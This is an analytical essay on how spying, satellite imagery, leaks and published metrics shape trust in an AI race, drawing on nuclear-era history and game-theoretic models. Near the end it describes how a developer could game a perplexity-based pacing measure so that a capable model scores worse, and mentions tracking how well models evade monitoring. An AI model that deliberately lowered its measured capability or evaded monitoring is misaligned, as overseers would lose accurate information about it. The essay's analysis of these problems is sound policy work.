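Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each get 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If Birch holds back with probability *p*, Alder gets 4*p* on average by holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, by racing. Alder does better by holding back only if *p* is above 2/3.

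Alder's leaders start out 60% confident that Birch is holding back, so they intend to race. Then their intelligence service, which is right 80% of the time whether Birch is racing or not, reports that Birch is holding back. Out of 100 such situations, Birch would be holding back in 60, and the service would correctly say so in 48 of them. Birch would be racing in the other 40, and the service would wrongly say it was holding back in 8 of them. A report that Birch is holding back is therefore correct in 48 cases out of 56, or about 86%. Alder's leaders are now confident enough to hold back.

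When Alder starts at 60% confidence, even a service that is right only slightly more than about 57% of the time can lift its confidence above 2/3. But if Alder started at 30%, a reassuring report from the 80% service would raise its confidence only to 63%, and Alder would still race. The less rivals trust each other to begin with, the more accurate their intelligence has to be.

Even a good intelligence service sometimes raises false alarms. Suppose both sides intend to hold back, and each has a service that is right 80% of the time. If the two services make mistakes independently, both sides receive reassuring reports only 64% of the time. In the other 36% of cases, at least one side is wrongly told that the other is racing and starts to race.

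For sides that start at 60% confidence, this is still a great improvement, since without spies both would race. Sides that start at 75% would both hold back without spies, but with them, a false report of racing cuts a side's confidence to 43%, and it races. Spying that lets a distrustful pair hold back 64% of the time would therefore cause at least one side of a trusting pair to race 36% of the time. The example assumes that each side acts on a single report. Governments that checked their evidence, or asked the other side to explain it, could avoid some of these mistakes. The American and Soviet negotiators of 1972 created a commission partly for that purpose.

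### When racing alone pays best

If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no report of restraint would help. Racing would be worth 3*p* + 2 to Alder, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back for every possible value of *p*. Even if Alder were certain that Birch was holding back, it would get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back too.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) explains what separates the two situations. In its model, exactly one of two countries will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country speeds up by neglecting safety, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that proceeds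 normally while the other speeds up has a chance *x* of coming first.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%. If both countries proceed normally, each has an even chance of coming first and an expected payoff of 6. A country that speeds up alone comes first 75% of the time, so its expected payoff is 8 − *c*. If *c* is 1, that payoff is 7 and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, it is 5, and both can hold back as long as each expects the other to. In general, both can hold back if *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

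Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and agree about the benefits and dangers. If the countries differed on either, spies could help in a different way from the one Katzke and Futerman describe. Suppose Alder's government thinks *c* is 1, then learns that Birch lost control of a powerful system during a test and barely managed to shut it down. Alder's government might now think *c* is 3, which could turn its prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Evidence of Birch's restraint could not do this, because racing would still be Alder's better choice with *c* at 1.

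Information about a rival's conduct is also more useful when the two sides face the same choice repeatedly and don't know when the race will end. Suppose Alder and Birch choose each year, using the payoffs in which racing alone is worth 5, and there is always a 90% chance of another year. If both hold back throughout, each can expect a total of 40. If Alder cheats, and Birch finds out after a year and races from then on, Alder gets 5 once and then 2 a year, for an expected total of 23. Alder would have to hide its cheating for at least eleven years to do better than 40. Good spies can therefore sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side knows that the other would soon discover any cheating and respond. But as Abraham and colleagues point out, cooperation breaks down if both sides know how many rounds there will be. Neither has a reason to hold back in the last round,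 so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

The threat of a response also fails to deter racing if the race could end before anyone responds, for example if AGI may arrive next month and the response would come next year. In the repeated version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. The countries find it easier to hold back when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the current round, provided that careful development brings enough benefit in the meantime.

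The speed and quality of monitoring also matter in two recent models of competing companies. One of them, *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)*, includes a delay between when a company develops a new capability and when it deploys it, at which point rivals can see it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build before its rivals respond, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to slow down. Spies who could see unreleased systems would give a company that broke the agreement less time to get ahead.

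In *Racing to Ruin (2026)*, when the danger of disaster is high enough compared with the profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the companies can monitor each other only imperfectly, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will stop first. They might all prefer to stop together, but a company that stops cannot be sure that the others will notice and do the same.

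## Does spying cost more in lost leads and hostility than it gives in reassurance?

The fullest debate on this question before 2022 took place in the comments on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (GAA, 2021), an essay that its author, who signs as GAA, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk. The essay examines the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project and concludes that spying on AI projects would probably make a catastrophe more likely. A reader on LessWrong objected that a leading project can't risk being careful unless it knows it is ahead.

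### What the Soviet spies delivered

Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. The spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees, though a surprising number held senior posts. The most valuable material they passed on was the design of the plutonium bomb.

The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another to form a critical mass, enough material to start a chain reaction. The Soviet Union struggled to produce uranium-235 because the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore. The poorer ore the Soviets had was good enough for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs a more difficult design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of metal from all sides. Squeezing helps because doubling the metal's density cuts the critical mass to a quarter. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs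 and Ted Hall, each gave Moscow this design without knowing about the other. The Soviets copied it for their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

The Soviet scientists worried that the design was American disinformation, and they had reason to think they would be executed if the test failed. Matching reports from two separate spies made the design easier to trust.

Historians disagree about how much time spies saved the Soviet bomb project. GAA quotes David Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies a saving of two to three years. Holloway thought the spies would have mattered even more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to their wartime reports. Michael Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists worked so hard to check and adapt what they received, but he grants that the spies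 "surely saved much uncertainty". GAA leans towards Holloway's view because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but describes the estimate as a subjective guess.

GAA suggests that even if the spies reduced only uncertainty, the Korean War might have come later, or not at all, without them. Stalin had turned down an earlier request from Kim Il Sung to support an invasion of South Korea because he feared that the Americans would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter them. But by then the Communists had also won the civil war in China and American troops had left South Korea, so Stalin might have agreed even without the bomb.

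If GAA is right about Korea, less uncertainty made the Soviet government bolder. The stolen designs made Stalin more confident in his own weapon without reassuring him about American intentions, and he took a larger risk.

The discovery of the spies also did damage. In 1946 the public learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in Canada, had passed secrets to Moscow. GAA cites research by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe to suggest that the revelation may have reduced the chance of putting nuclear weapons under international control. That chance was already poor, because the American plan of that year would have let the United States keep its bombs until a control system was running, and the Soviet Union was by then working on its own bomb.

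Fuchs confessed in January 1950. The next month the American Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for an all-out programme to build hydrogen bombs, partly because they feared what Fuchs might have told Moscow about them. A government that catches a spy knows that its lead has probably shrunk, but not by how much, so it has a new reason to hurry. GAA does not count this kind of harm.

### Ted Hall's defence

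Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. According to notes from the KGB's archives, he said the Soviet Union should know about the bomb and "stay abreast of the progress of experiments and construction", so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. In the 1990s, after the American government released the decrypted cables that exposed him, Hall defended himself on similar grounds. He suggested that without his help there might have been an atomic war, such as an American attack on China in 1949 or the early 1950s.

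Hall was defending deterrence. He wanted the Soviet Union to be strong enough that the United States would not dare to threaten it, and did not expect his reports to reassure anybody. Warning Soviet diplomats before a peace conference would have required far less than a bomb design. Hall later claimed that he had originally meant only to tell them that the bomb project existed. GAA doubts this because of what he said in 1944 about experiments and construction.

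Nobody can know whether the United States would have attacked China. In its four years as the only nuclear power, it used no nuclear weapons after Nagasaki. It also used none in Korea, when it had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union had very few, although fear of a Soviet response in Europe may have been one reason. If the spies helped bring about the Korean War, Hall's account leaves out a large part of the harm they did.

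Hall's argument is even weaker when applied to AI. Two nuclear powers can leave their bombs in storage, but two projects with powerful AI would normally use it, and each system in use could cause an accident. A balance of power might still protect a country from domination by its rival, which was Hall's concern, but it wouldn't make either side's AI safer.

### The case against spying on AI projects

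GAA relies mainly on the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the danger is greatest when rivals are hostile, can see each other's progress and are close together in the race. Spying should increase hostility, reveal progress and narrow the gap, and so increase the danger. GAA also considers a model by Stafford and colleagues, then unpublished, in which a very hostile project that is behind may become less reckless if it catches up. GAA judges that the extra hostility would probably outweigh this benefit. People who worry about AI might therefore want to help prevent spying even if they do not care which project wins.

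The claim about seeing a rival's progress is the weakest part of this case, because the 2013 model's own formulas show that seeing that progress can make a race safer when enmity is moderate.

Whether spying narrows the gap depends on who does it. GAA pointed out that spying can help a laggard catch up but can hardly help a leader get further ahead, unless the leader is behind in some particular area. A leader that spies on a laggard can therefore gain reassurance without losing any of its lead. GAA did not draw this conclusion, and treated all spying as having the same effect.

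The 2013 rule that a leader's safety equals its lead divided by its rival's enmity gives a rough way to compare the harms and benefits of spying. Suppose Alder leads Birch by 0.6 but believes its lead is only 0.2, and Birch's enmity is 0.5. Alder chooses a safety of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. It then spies on Birch and learns the truth, but Birch catches the spies and its enmity doubles to 1. Alder's safety still rises to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. If Birch also spies on Alder and steals enough to halve the gap, Alder's safety drops to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%, which is worse than if nobody had spied. In this example, reassurance lowers the risk by more than the doubled enmity raises it, and spying becomes harmful overall only when Birch steals from Alder. If Alder had already known its true lead, the added hostility would have raised the risk with no reassurance to offset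 it.

How much a laggard can steal depends on what it lacks. GAA expected spying to matter less if the scaling hypothesis is true, meaning that making models large enough with existing techniques will eventually produce AI that transforms society. In that case, there may be no great secret like the plutonium design, and a laggard would need computers and money instead. Spies could still pass on engineering details, but they would find it much harder to pass on what researchers call taste, a sense of which problems are worth working on that students learn from their supervisors over years.

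This reasoning leaves out model weights. Nuclear spies could copy a bomb design, but they could not steal enough of the fuel, which took enormous factories to make. Nunn May delivered 162 micrograms of uranium-235, far too little for a weapon. An AI developer's enormous spending on computing produces a file of weights, and a thief who copies that file gets the finished model. If scale matters most, stealing weights saves a laggard more, because each model costs more to train. The thief would still need chips to run the model and skilled people to build the next one.

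GAA also suggests that the Allies' purchases of uranium ore might have delayed the Soviet bomb much longer if the plutonium design had stayed secret. Controls on AI chips and AI secrets might likewise strengthen each other, since a country with few chips gains a great deal from a stolen method that uses them more efficiently.

The Manhattan Project may be a poor guide to who will steal AI secrets. In a report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), participants in a discussion of AI and nuclear weapons noted that governments developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, while private companies do most AI research for commercial purposes. Most spies in the Manhattan Project acted out of political conviction, since they risked decades in prison or death. GAA told a commenter that money would probably matter more in AI, because a corporate spy usually risks only dismissal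 or a lawsuit. GAA also cited A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who learned about nuclear technology at a lightly guarded civilian plant in the Netherlands and took that knowledge to Pakistan's weapons programme.

Companies can also copy from a rival without breaking into anything. The American government has accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. Distillation is a common technique, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products. If the accusation is right, distillation has probably helped the Chinese companies catch up, and it has angered the Americans without giving either side a reason to slow down. A company that copies a released model learns little about what its rival is preparing next.

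The reader on LessWrong doubted that spying makes rivals much more hostile, arguing that even allies spy on each other and that governments that catch a spy mostly protest as a formality. The reader thought most hostility in an AI race would come from wanting to own the results, or from believing that a rival's AI would be worse than one with random goals. GAA replied that governments do expect some spying and hardly react to it, but that finding an unsuspected spy in an especially sensitive post probably makes them much more hostile.

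Cold War examples support both answers. The superpowers accepted each other's satellites, but the U-2 incident helped to wreck a summit. How much spying can hurt or help also depends on how hostile the rivals already are. Two governments that already regard each other's victory as a disaster can't become much more hostile over a captured spy. The damage would be greatest between rivals that still trust each other enough to negotiate, but those rivals are also the most likely to show restraint when reassured.

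### Would a leader without spies assume the worst?

The reader's main objection was that GAA contradicted itself. GAA valued a large lead because it gives the leader time for safety work, but it also favored preventing the spying that could show the leader how large its lead was. The reader argued that without this information, a cautious leader should assume its rival is at least level and devote as little as it can to safety, which makes a lead nobody knows about worthless.

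American officials did not behave this way before the first Soviet nuclear test. They knew little about the Soviet programme and assumed a bomb was years away. In July 1949, less than two months before the test, the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. American work on the hydrogen bomb had moved slowly since the war, and President Truman made it a priority only after the test. The United States was ahead and stayed calm because it didn't know how close the Soviets were. Accurate intelligence would have made it speed up sooner. During the war, the same government had feared the worst about Germany. The reader's argument works when the leader in a race is frightened, but GAA's conclusion is more reliable when the leader is complacent.

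The reader also argued that models of AI races leave out most of what rivals might do. A government that suspects a rival is far ahead, and believes the winner will take everything, might attack with nuclear weapons, start a conventional war, or try to cut off the rival's supplies. Companies could lobby governments to restrict a competitor, or use any underhand business tactic. The reader thought a model that omits one such option may fail completely, and so saw little support for prioritising the prevention of espionage. Another commenter answered that scepticism this strong would rule out almost any prediction about the future. The reader replied that their doubt was about relying on game theory alone. GAA found the point about drastic action interesting but was not sure it was correct.

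An accurate report would remove a false suspicion. But if it shows that a rival is about to win, it makes an attack more likely, as with the nuclear first strike that Miller imagined, and it may also help the attacker pick the target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) later built a strategy on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect sabotage from its rivals. The threat can restrain a state only if that state believes its rivals would notice the bid in time, so the strategy depends heavily on intelligence. The strategy also gives every state a reason to treat foreign spying as preparation for an attack, which makes GAA's worry about hostility more serious than it was in 2021.

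Some later work supports the reader's view that uncertainty is dangerous. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody is sure what the technology can do and governments may miscalculate. But she proposes shortening that period by developing AGI faster. Spying might reduce uncertainty about a rival's progress, but it could not reveal what AGI will be like when neither government has built it.

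Spying that reveals a large lead can also alarm the side that is behind. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI development closely, with capable spies and analysts. It also warns that a country with a large enough lead could interfere with its adversaries' AI projects and build a decisive economic and military advantage. If Alder is a year ahead and both sides know it, Alder can take longer over its tests, but Birch has those same extra months to decide whether to let Alder finish. The reader considered how information would affect a leader's safety work and how suspicion might provoke an attack, but did not ask what happens when the same information calms one side and frightens the other.

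### Public results and secret methods

GAA's best answer was to separate a project's achievements from its techniques. The Manhattan Project kept both secret, but in an AI race everyone might know which projects exist and roughly how capable they are, while the methods stay hidden. Projects could then judge the size of a lead without spies. Spying would only narrow that lead and create hostility, "making a bad situation worse".

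This removes the contradiction if achievements really are public. It doesn't show that spying is harmful when they are hidden, which is the situation the reader was describing. It also requires projects to know which information is safe to release, and the United States, the first country to build a nuclear bomb, found that difficult.

On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official history that outlined how the Manhattan Project had worked but left out important technical details. It did so partly to make clear what thousands of former employees could and could not talk about. General Groves thought the most technical secrets were the ones that mattered. His critics thought that knowing the general outline would save a rival a lot of time, and Gordin considers them "more right than wrong". Soviet engineers used the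 report as a checklist of problems to solve and as an introduction to nuclear engineering. An AI developer that published only its test scores would give away much less. Still, Groves was extremely concerned about security, and even he misjudged what would help a rival.

Withholding everything can be revealing too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

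In response to GAA's distinction, the reader asked, "How do you arrange for honest and credible disclosure of those things?" Nobody in the exchange answered. A project might exaggerate its results to discourage competitors or attract investors, or play them down to avoid regulation or sabotage, and its rivals know this.

Spies could be part of the answer. If Birch publishes its test results and Alder has even one good source inside Birch, Alder can check some of the figures, and Birch has less reason to lie if it suspects such a source exists. The Soviet scientists trusted the plutonium design more once two spies had supplied it, and a published figure likewise deserves more trust when it matches a spy's report. Alder would need to confirm only a few numbers, which is much less intrusive than discovering everything for itself. Neither GAA nor the reader suggested combining publication with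 spying. Inspectors, or technical methods that prove a claim without exposing the system behind it, might confirm the figures with less hostility.

The reader had also raised the more radical possibility of abolishing secrecy altogether, by force if necessary, so that there would be nothing to spy on. The commenter who had found the reader too sceptical objected that giving everything away would shrink the lead even more than spying would, and would make sense only if hostility were by far the most important danger.

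*Hot Take*, a later forum post by Jordan, questions whether a shrinking lead is such a loss. In the extreme case Jordan describes, anyone could easily steal any trained model, so training one would bring no profit or military advantage and hardly anyone would pay for it. In practice, several companies have kept training expensive models and giving the weights away, and a model that rivals steal after six months can earn a lot of money before then. A government that expected to win within weeks of finishing its system would not be discouraged unless thieves were almost certain to steal it immediately.

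### Better security with some spies left over

Preventing espionage also has drawbacks, as GAA acknowledged. Secrecy may keep safety concerns from reaching everyone who needs to hear them and make it harder for outsiders to understand how AI systems work. The historian Alex Wellerstein found that nuclear secrecy, once established, did not go away quickly. Background checks can also backfire. During the Cold War, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, on unproven allegations of spying, and he later built missiles for China. If conscientious AI projects are the only ones that screen their staff strictly, their competitors can hire the people they reject.

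In May 2022, Ladish and Heim argued in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that AI developers needed much stronger protection against hackers, especially those working for states. A reader of their post agreed, but noted that espionage could sometimes reduce the risk, because developers might be less tempted to cut corners if they had intelligence that their competitors were still far from transformative AI. The reader added that spying could also be an imperfect way to monitor compliance with treaties or informal agreements. The reader still expected better security to do more good than harm, but didn't estimate either.

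The commenter thought that laboratories could keep out most attackers but probably not the best-equipped states, which could recruit insiders or tamper with suppliers to get at least the source code. Ladish and Heim considered this an open question. If the commenter is right, better security would stop many criminals and smaller competitors, whose spying reassures nobody, while the governments most able to start a war could still see inside the laboratories. Those governments could also steal what they found. A laboratory that wanted to protect its lead without frightening them would have to guard its code and weights much more closely than evidence of its progress.

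## How much of a rival's AI work can be seen from outside?

Shulman and Armstrong expected AI projects to be harder to monitor than nuclear ones, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers. The research is still hard to see, but the computers now fill some of the world's largest industrial buildings, and anyone who buys satellite images can watch the construction. An outsider can therefore estimate a rival's computing power much more accurately than they can tell what the rival is using it for.

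| Sign | What it reveals | When it appears | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Roughly how much computing power a country could install | Months before the chips are running | Smuggled chips don't appear, and a stockpile can look like a surge |
| Buildings, power and cooling | The size of a site and roughly when it will open | A year or two ahead | Tenants may use the computers from another country |
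| Hiring | Which kinds of work a company is expanding | Months ahead | Advertisements may be vague or false |
| Research papers | Methods, sometimes in detail | When the company chooses, if ever | Companies keep back their best methods |
| Leaks by staff | Plans and unreleased results | At any time | The leaker may exaggerate or know only part |
| Released models | What a system can do when anyone tests it | Months after training | The company may already have something better |
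| Unreleased models | The company's real position | Only when the company, a leaker or a spy reveals it | Outsiders may take silence for weakness |
| New algorithms | How much more the same chips can do | Often only when a finished model appears | No purchase or building gives them away |

### Measuring a data centre from orbit

The research group Epoch AI has used satellite pictures to study Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

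Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a building full of AI chips needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it on the roof where a satellite can photograph it. The analysts count and measure the cooling units, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work out how much power the computers inside could draw. At Horinger, the analysts ruled out one of the three zones because its buildings look nearly identical to the others but have far fewer cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary servers. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with room for computers drawing 286 megawatts.

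Smaller clues show whether a building is in use. One picture showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades move while the satellite records each colour in turn. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a dated record of the site, also mentions cars parked outside one building and a local government notice that another building had completed its acceptance filing.

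No picture shows which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips come into use four months after they are sold. Epoch AI also assumed that about 76% of the racks were occupied, a figure from reports on the Horinger area. On these assumptions, three of the buildings were running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Cottier and Bye counted each 910C as about 0.76 of an Nvidia H100 and put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much.

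The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 even if the American figure is exact. The unit is also rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts divide a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, and a chip with slow memory or poor connections to its neighbours may run far below its peak. But even at the top of the range, Horinger is a small fraction of the size of Colossus 2.

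Construction is also visible long before a data center opens. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI expects a building now under construction to open in early 2028, because earlier ones opened about two years after work on the shell began. A government that fears a sudden surge in a rival's computing power can therefore get the kind of warning that would let it wait. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that satellite images could also help monitor future agreements on AI, as one tool among several.

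### Why a small data centre need not mean a weak rival

Horinger's estimated capacity is almost the same as the world record in August 2024, which a Google site held with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every seven months since then. At that rate, a fourteenfold gap equals about 27 months of growth. The gap between the countries' best models has been much smaller. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, put the American lead at three to six months, widening to nine as the US government and American laboratories cut off Chinese access to chips and models.

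One reason is that Chinese companies use a lot of computers outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power they can reach remotely at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. A satellite over Inner Mongolia can't see any of these computers, and a satellite over a data centre in another country can't identify its customers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) noted that a data centre's location is generally a poor guide to who uses it. Ownership can also mislead. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI company as the owner of Colossus 1 but Anthropic as its user.

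*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much computing power it rents. If the cloud companies track this, they don't publish the figures or, as far as its author knows, give them to the US government. American companies' billing records may therefore contain some of the best evidence about Chinese AI, and the government could ask for them without spying on China.

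Better methods also weaken the connection between computing power and capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that much regulation assumes AI improves mainly when developers train larger models. As long as that was true, outsiders could follow progress through chips and electricity. Companies have since found other ways to improve models, such as letting them reason longer before answering. Parekh adds that Chinese companies distilled American models and used smuggled Nvidia chips, neither of which a picture of Horinger would show.

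Computing power could matter more later, during an intelligence explosion, when a country with many more chips could run many more AI researchers at once. A rival with equally good software might not keep up. To judge that risk, a government would need to know its rival's total computing power, including what it rents. The size of one campus is only a small part of that information.

### Papers, job advertisements and leaks

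In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models. Senior American officials said they were surprised. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold took this as evidence that a government that counts chips and data centres can miss an advance in algorithms.

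DeepSeek had not hidden very much, however. It previewed its reasoning model in November 2024. In December it published a long technical report on the model underlying R1, including the number of chips and the estimated cost of the final training run. Anyone who read Chinese AI research closely had several weeks' notice. The officials may have been surprised mainly because they had not been reading it.

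Other companies publish much less. In March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition as one reason. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov inferred an atomic project from the sudden silence of foreign physicists. A similar silence is harder to interpret when most of an industry has stopped publishing its best work.

Job advertisements sometimes reveal a company's plans. A company that advertises for electrical grid engineers is probably planning a data centre, and one that recruits chip designers may want its own chips. But posting a misleading advertisement costs almost nothing. Hiring will also become less informative as AI systems do more of the research, because a laboratory can expand by running more copies of a model instead of recruiting people. Anthropic has begun to report how much of its AI research its own AI performs,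 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Leaks can reveal AI work months before release. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a discovery called Q*, which some staff thought might be a step towards AGI. Ten months later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which the press later traced back to Q*. The leak hinted at real progress, but it described a system that could do school mathematics, so a foreign analyst could hardly have known whether it was a breakthrough or gossip.

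A more recent leak, the transcript of a private four-hour session with investors, contained far more detail. In it, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the company's computers, its training methods and Huawei's AI systems. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the transcript as important because it is so specific, but checks the main claims against technical papers and supply-chain data. Checking them was sensible because a founder talking to investors has a strong incentive to sound impressive.

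### Abilities that outsiders hear about late

Anybody can test a released model, which makes it the best public evidence of what a company can do. But the company has usually made further progress by the time it releases the model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In between, it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, so competitors who judged OpenAI by ChatGPT underestimated the company.

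In a more serious example, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had made the discoveries "in recent months" and told the US government first. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers.

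For an unknown period, two companies and one government knew about an important ability that other governments would badly have wanted to know about. Satellite pictures of the companies' data centres would not have revealed it. The companies are keeping their methods secret because the methods are dangerous, and they are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. A foreign analyst who knew those dates could estimate how quickly the best unreleased models were improving and how far one company was ahead of the other.

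Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave a public hint in July. It described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found using a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. A careful reader could have guessed that stronger models would find more serious weaknesses, but not that they would do so within months.

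If discoveries like these let a government read its rival's encrypted messages, it would learn far more about the rival's AI projects than it could from satellites. Even if the government could not read them, the rival might fear that it could and start to assume that its laboratories had no secrets left.

### Figures that companies publish about themselves

A company can tell its rivals about unreleased work by publishing internal measurements, as OpenAI did with perplexity in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next word in a text it hasn't seen (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word), and lower is better. If the model gave the correct word a probability of *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so a model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

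Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's published record shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It then shows a huge improvement by GPT-6.2 and a further one in the next model, which OpenAI had not yet released. Competitors therefore learned that OpenAI had a better model in reserve and that the first stage of its training was improving quickly again. OpenAI wanted a slower race, but a competitor could easily take this information about its capabilities as a reason to hurry.

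Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own curve. Each company measures differently, so outsiders can compare how steeply the two curves fall but not the numbers themselves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). They cannot tell from the curves which company is ahead, the main thing a nervous competitor would want to know.

Each curve also leaves out progress from reinforcement learning. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Kaplan's broader index of capability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether this also applies to the leading companies' closed models.

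Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support Kaplan's warning that developers could easily game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they observe that an extremely capable model could do without the letter Z. Suppose one word in a hundred contains a Z, and a developer trains its model to assign such words almost no probability, so that each has a loss of 10. If the model's loss on all other words is 0.90, its average loss is now about 0.99. The model scores noticeably worse but can still do almost everything it could before.

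A poor score should therefore do little to reassure a rival. Anthropic also proposes to track other things, including overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have, which would make its figures easier to believe than if it published them alone.

### Spies and invented sources

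A human spy could report on an unreleased model or a planned training run, neither of which a satellite can photograph. AI can translate and sort stolen documents faster than any team of analysts, and check a source's claims against thousands of public records. But it also makes it much easier to invent a source.

In 2019 the Associated Press investigated the LinkedIn profile of Katie Jones, who supposedly worked at a Washington think tank and had connected with several well-placed people in foreign policy. The think tank had never employed her, and experts concluded that a computer had generated her face. Someone could now also give a fake person like this a voice, years of messages and plausible computer code.

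A false source can help start a war even without AI. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials, who worked mostly from German summaries of the interviews, used the story in their case for invading Iraq in 2003. Curveball later admitted he had made it up. An invented engineer at a foreign AI laboratory could similarly mislead analysts, and AI could write the supporting technical documents.

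Checking one source against another may also become less useful. Soviet scientists trusted the plutonium bomb design more because Fuchs and Hall had supplied it separately. If one deceiver can invent ten engineers whose stories match, the match is weak evidence unless an intelligence officer has met some of them. Meeting people in secret is dangerous, and it is also slow, which is a problem if the rival's AI is improving every month.

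### Threatening sabotage on the strength of a report

Errors of this kind could be disastrous under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, the strategy of threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence might overcome even its rivals' nuclear weapons, so the rivals would not wait to find out how it meant to use that power. If every state expects this reaction, none should try to gain such control.

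MAIM's name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but the two need different kinds of intelligence. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation will know when it has been attacked, whereas MAIM calls for action before the rival succeeds, when there may be nothing so obvious to see. Spying is therefore the first of the escalating measures that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. They also want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer products, and they cite Open Skies as a precedent for greater openness.

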